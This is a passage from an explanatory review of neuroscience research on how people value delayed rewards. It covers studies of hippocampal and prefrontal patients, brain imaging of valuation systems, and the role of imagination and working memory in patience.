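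In the other study, *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting* (2015), Kwan, Craver and colleagues used participants' real plans as cues, such as a granddaughter's birthday party. Most of the patients became more willing to wait for larger rewards, including many who did poorly on a test of imagining the future. They may have known enough about their granddaughters for the cue to work without picturing the party. Palombo and colleagues point out that Kwan and colleagues did not ask the patients what the cues had brought to mind, so this explanation is untested.

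Ciaramelli, Bianconi and colleagues (2021), in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation*, studied 12 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and 41 healthy people. The patients discounted later rewards more steeply than the healthy group, but imagining future events made both groups more willing to wait. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex therefore seems important for valuing later rewards even in the ordinary task, while the hippocampus does not.

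By contrast, *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that among people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, those with worse episodic memory and future thinking discount more steeply. But dementia affects many abilities at once, so the steeper discounting could have another cause. Rats also become more impatient after damage to the hippocampus. Palombo and colleagues think this may be because rats must learn the rewards and delays through experience, whereas people can read them off a screen.

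The same difference could matter for everyday decisions. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement may have to construct information that a money task provides. These patients' normal answers about $100 in a year therefore don't show that they could plan for retirement as well as anyone else.

### Brain activity during choices

Researchers can't observe a value signal directly, so they estimate a person's discount rate, k, from her choices and use it to calculate how much each offer is worth to her. They then use a scanner to look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with these values. If her k is 0.1 per day, $40 in ten days is worth $20 to her, so a region that represents value should respond about equally to that offer and to $20 now.

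McClure and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people have two valuation systems. According to *The neural mechanisms of inter-temporal decision-making* (Peters and Büchel, 2011), the first system responds to immediate rewards and includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in processing rewards. The second represents more delayed rewards and includes the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the front of the brain. The proposal resembles beta-delta discounting.

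Kable and Glimcher argued in 2007 that a single brain system values both immediate and delayed rewards. They found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value people placed on rewards at every delay. These regions might respond strongly to immediate rewards because people value them more.

Making the delayed rewards larger can separate the two explanations. Peters and Büchel describe a later experiment in which participants valued the delayed rewards about as much as the rewards in choices with an immediate option. Activity in the same regions tracked the value of the delayed rewards even when no reward was immediate. This is evidence against a system that responds only to immediate rewards, although Kapetaniou and Soutschek note that the striatum may still respond more strongly to immediate rewards than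 to delayed ones.

The single-system account doesn't explain what the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex does. Many researchers think this area restrains the impulse to take the sooner reward. The main evidence is that people chose later rewards less often after magnetic pulses through the skull made the area less excitable.

Kapetaniou and Soutschek propose instead that this area constructs the value of abstract future rewards and keeps it up to date in working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. The area then influences the regions that represent each option's value. On either account, disrupting the area would make people less patient, because it could weaken their restraint or their idea of what the later reward is worth.

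On the first account, the designer stays on the sofa because she can't resist the television, even though she knows how valuable the contract is. On the second, she stays because she never forms a strong enough idea of the contract's value for it to compete with the television.

Kapetaniou and Soutschek's best argument comes from other mental tasks. If patience depended on restraining impulses, patient people should be good at tasks that require suppressing an automatic response. Studies have found little sign of this. Patience is, however, related to working memory. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex linked to demanding working-memory tasks was also higher when people made patient choices, particularly when the two options were close in value.

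They also cite experiments on the temporo-parietal junction, an area toward the back and side of the brain that seems to help people simulate future events. When researchers disrupted its activity, participants became less patient, and the activity representing later rewards weakened in the striatum and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A failure to restrain impulses doesn't easily explain why the brain would represent the later reward less distinctly.

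The link with working memory has another possible explanation, though. People with a good working memory may be better at comparing returns or doing mental arithmetic, which would help them in a money task even if they had no clearer idea of the future. And if the tasks that test restraint measure it imprecisely, a real link between restraint and patience would look weak.

Kapetaniou and Soutschek warn against reverse inference, or inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is active during many tasks, so its activity doesn't prove that people are restraining themselves. The same objection applies to their own view that this activity reflects the construction of value. For example, the area was less active when the options included added "0" payments. This could mean that people had less need to restrain themselves, or that the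 later reward had become less abstract relative to the sooner one. They present their account as a hypothesis and suggest testing whether imagining the future takes as much effort as their account implies.

Other findings suggest that the brain handles some kinds of patience separately. In several experiments, stimulating the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, changed how willing people were to give up access to a sooner reward in advance, but not how often they chose the later reward in ordinary choices. Kapetaniou and Soutschek connect this area with metacognition, or knowledge of your own thinking, since people have to recognise their impatience before they see a reason to commit themselves. Bulley and Schacter have suggested that metacognition also improves how people imagine the future, but nobody has shown that people with better metacognition are more patient in general.

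### Evidence from everyday decisions

In most of the experiments on brain activity, imagination and amnesia, researchers told participants the amounts and the dates, so participants had to construct only part of the value. The results may therefore underestimate how much imagination matters when people have to supply everything themselves. The results could also overestimate its importance, because researchers often told participants what to imagine, while the saver and the designer might not imagine anything.

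People may construct values even when a choice involves no delay. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* reports that hippocampal activity was related to how long people took to make simple value-based decisions. They may have been recalling past experiences or imagining how each option would turn out. The timing alone can't show which, but it suggests that memory could contribute to ordinary choices that don't require patience.

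Juarez's dissertation came closer to studying an important decision by asking people to imagine a future career. In a pilot study, people who enjoyed imagining the career more also showed a larger increase in their preference for it. But preferences for the imagined career did not change significantly more than preferences for a comparison career, so the enjoyment may have reflected how much people already liked the career. Across all the dissertation's studies, which included both money and careers, imagining had small and inconsistent effects.

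The clearest change in a real decision came from a programme that taught older workers the benefits of claiming their state pension later. Gabaix and Laibson report that a year afterwards, the programme had reduced early retirement by four percentage points. They take this as support for their view that people act more patiently when they can foresee the consequences better. But the workers may have just learned a fact, such as how much a pension grows if one waits, without forming a clearer picture of their lives in retirement.
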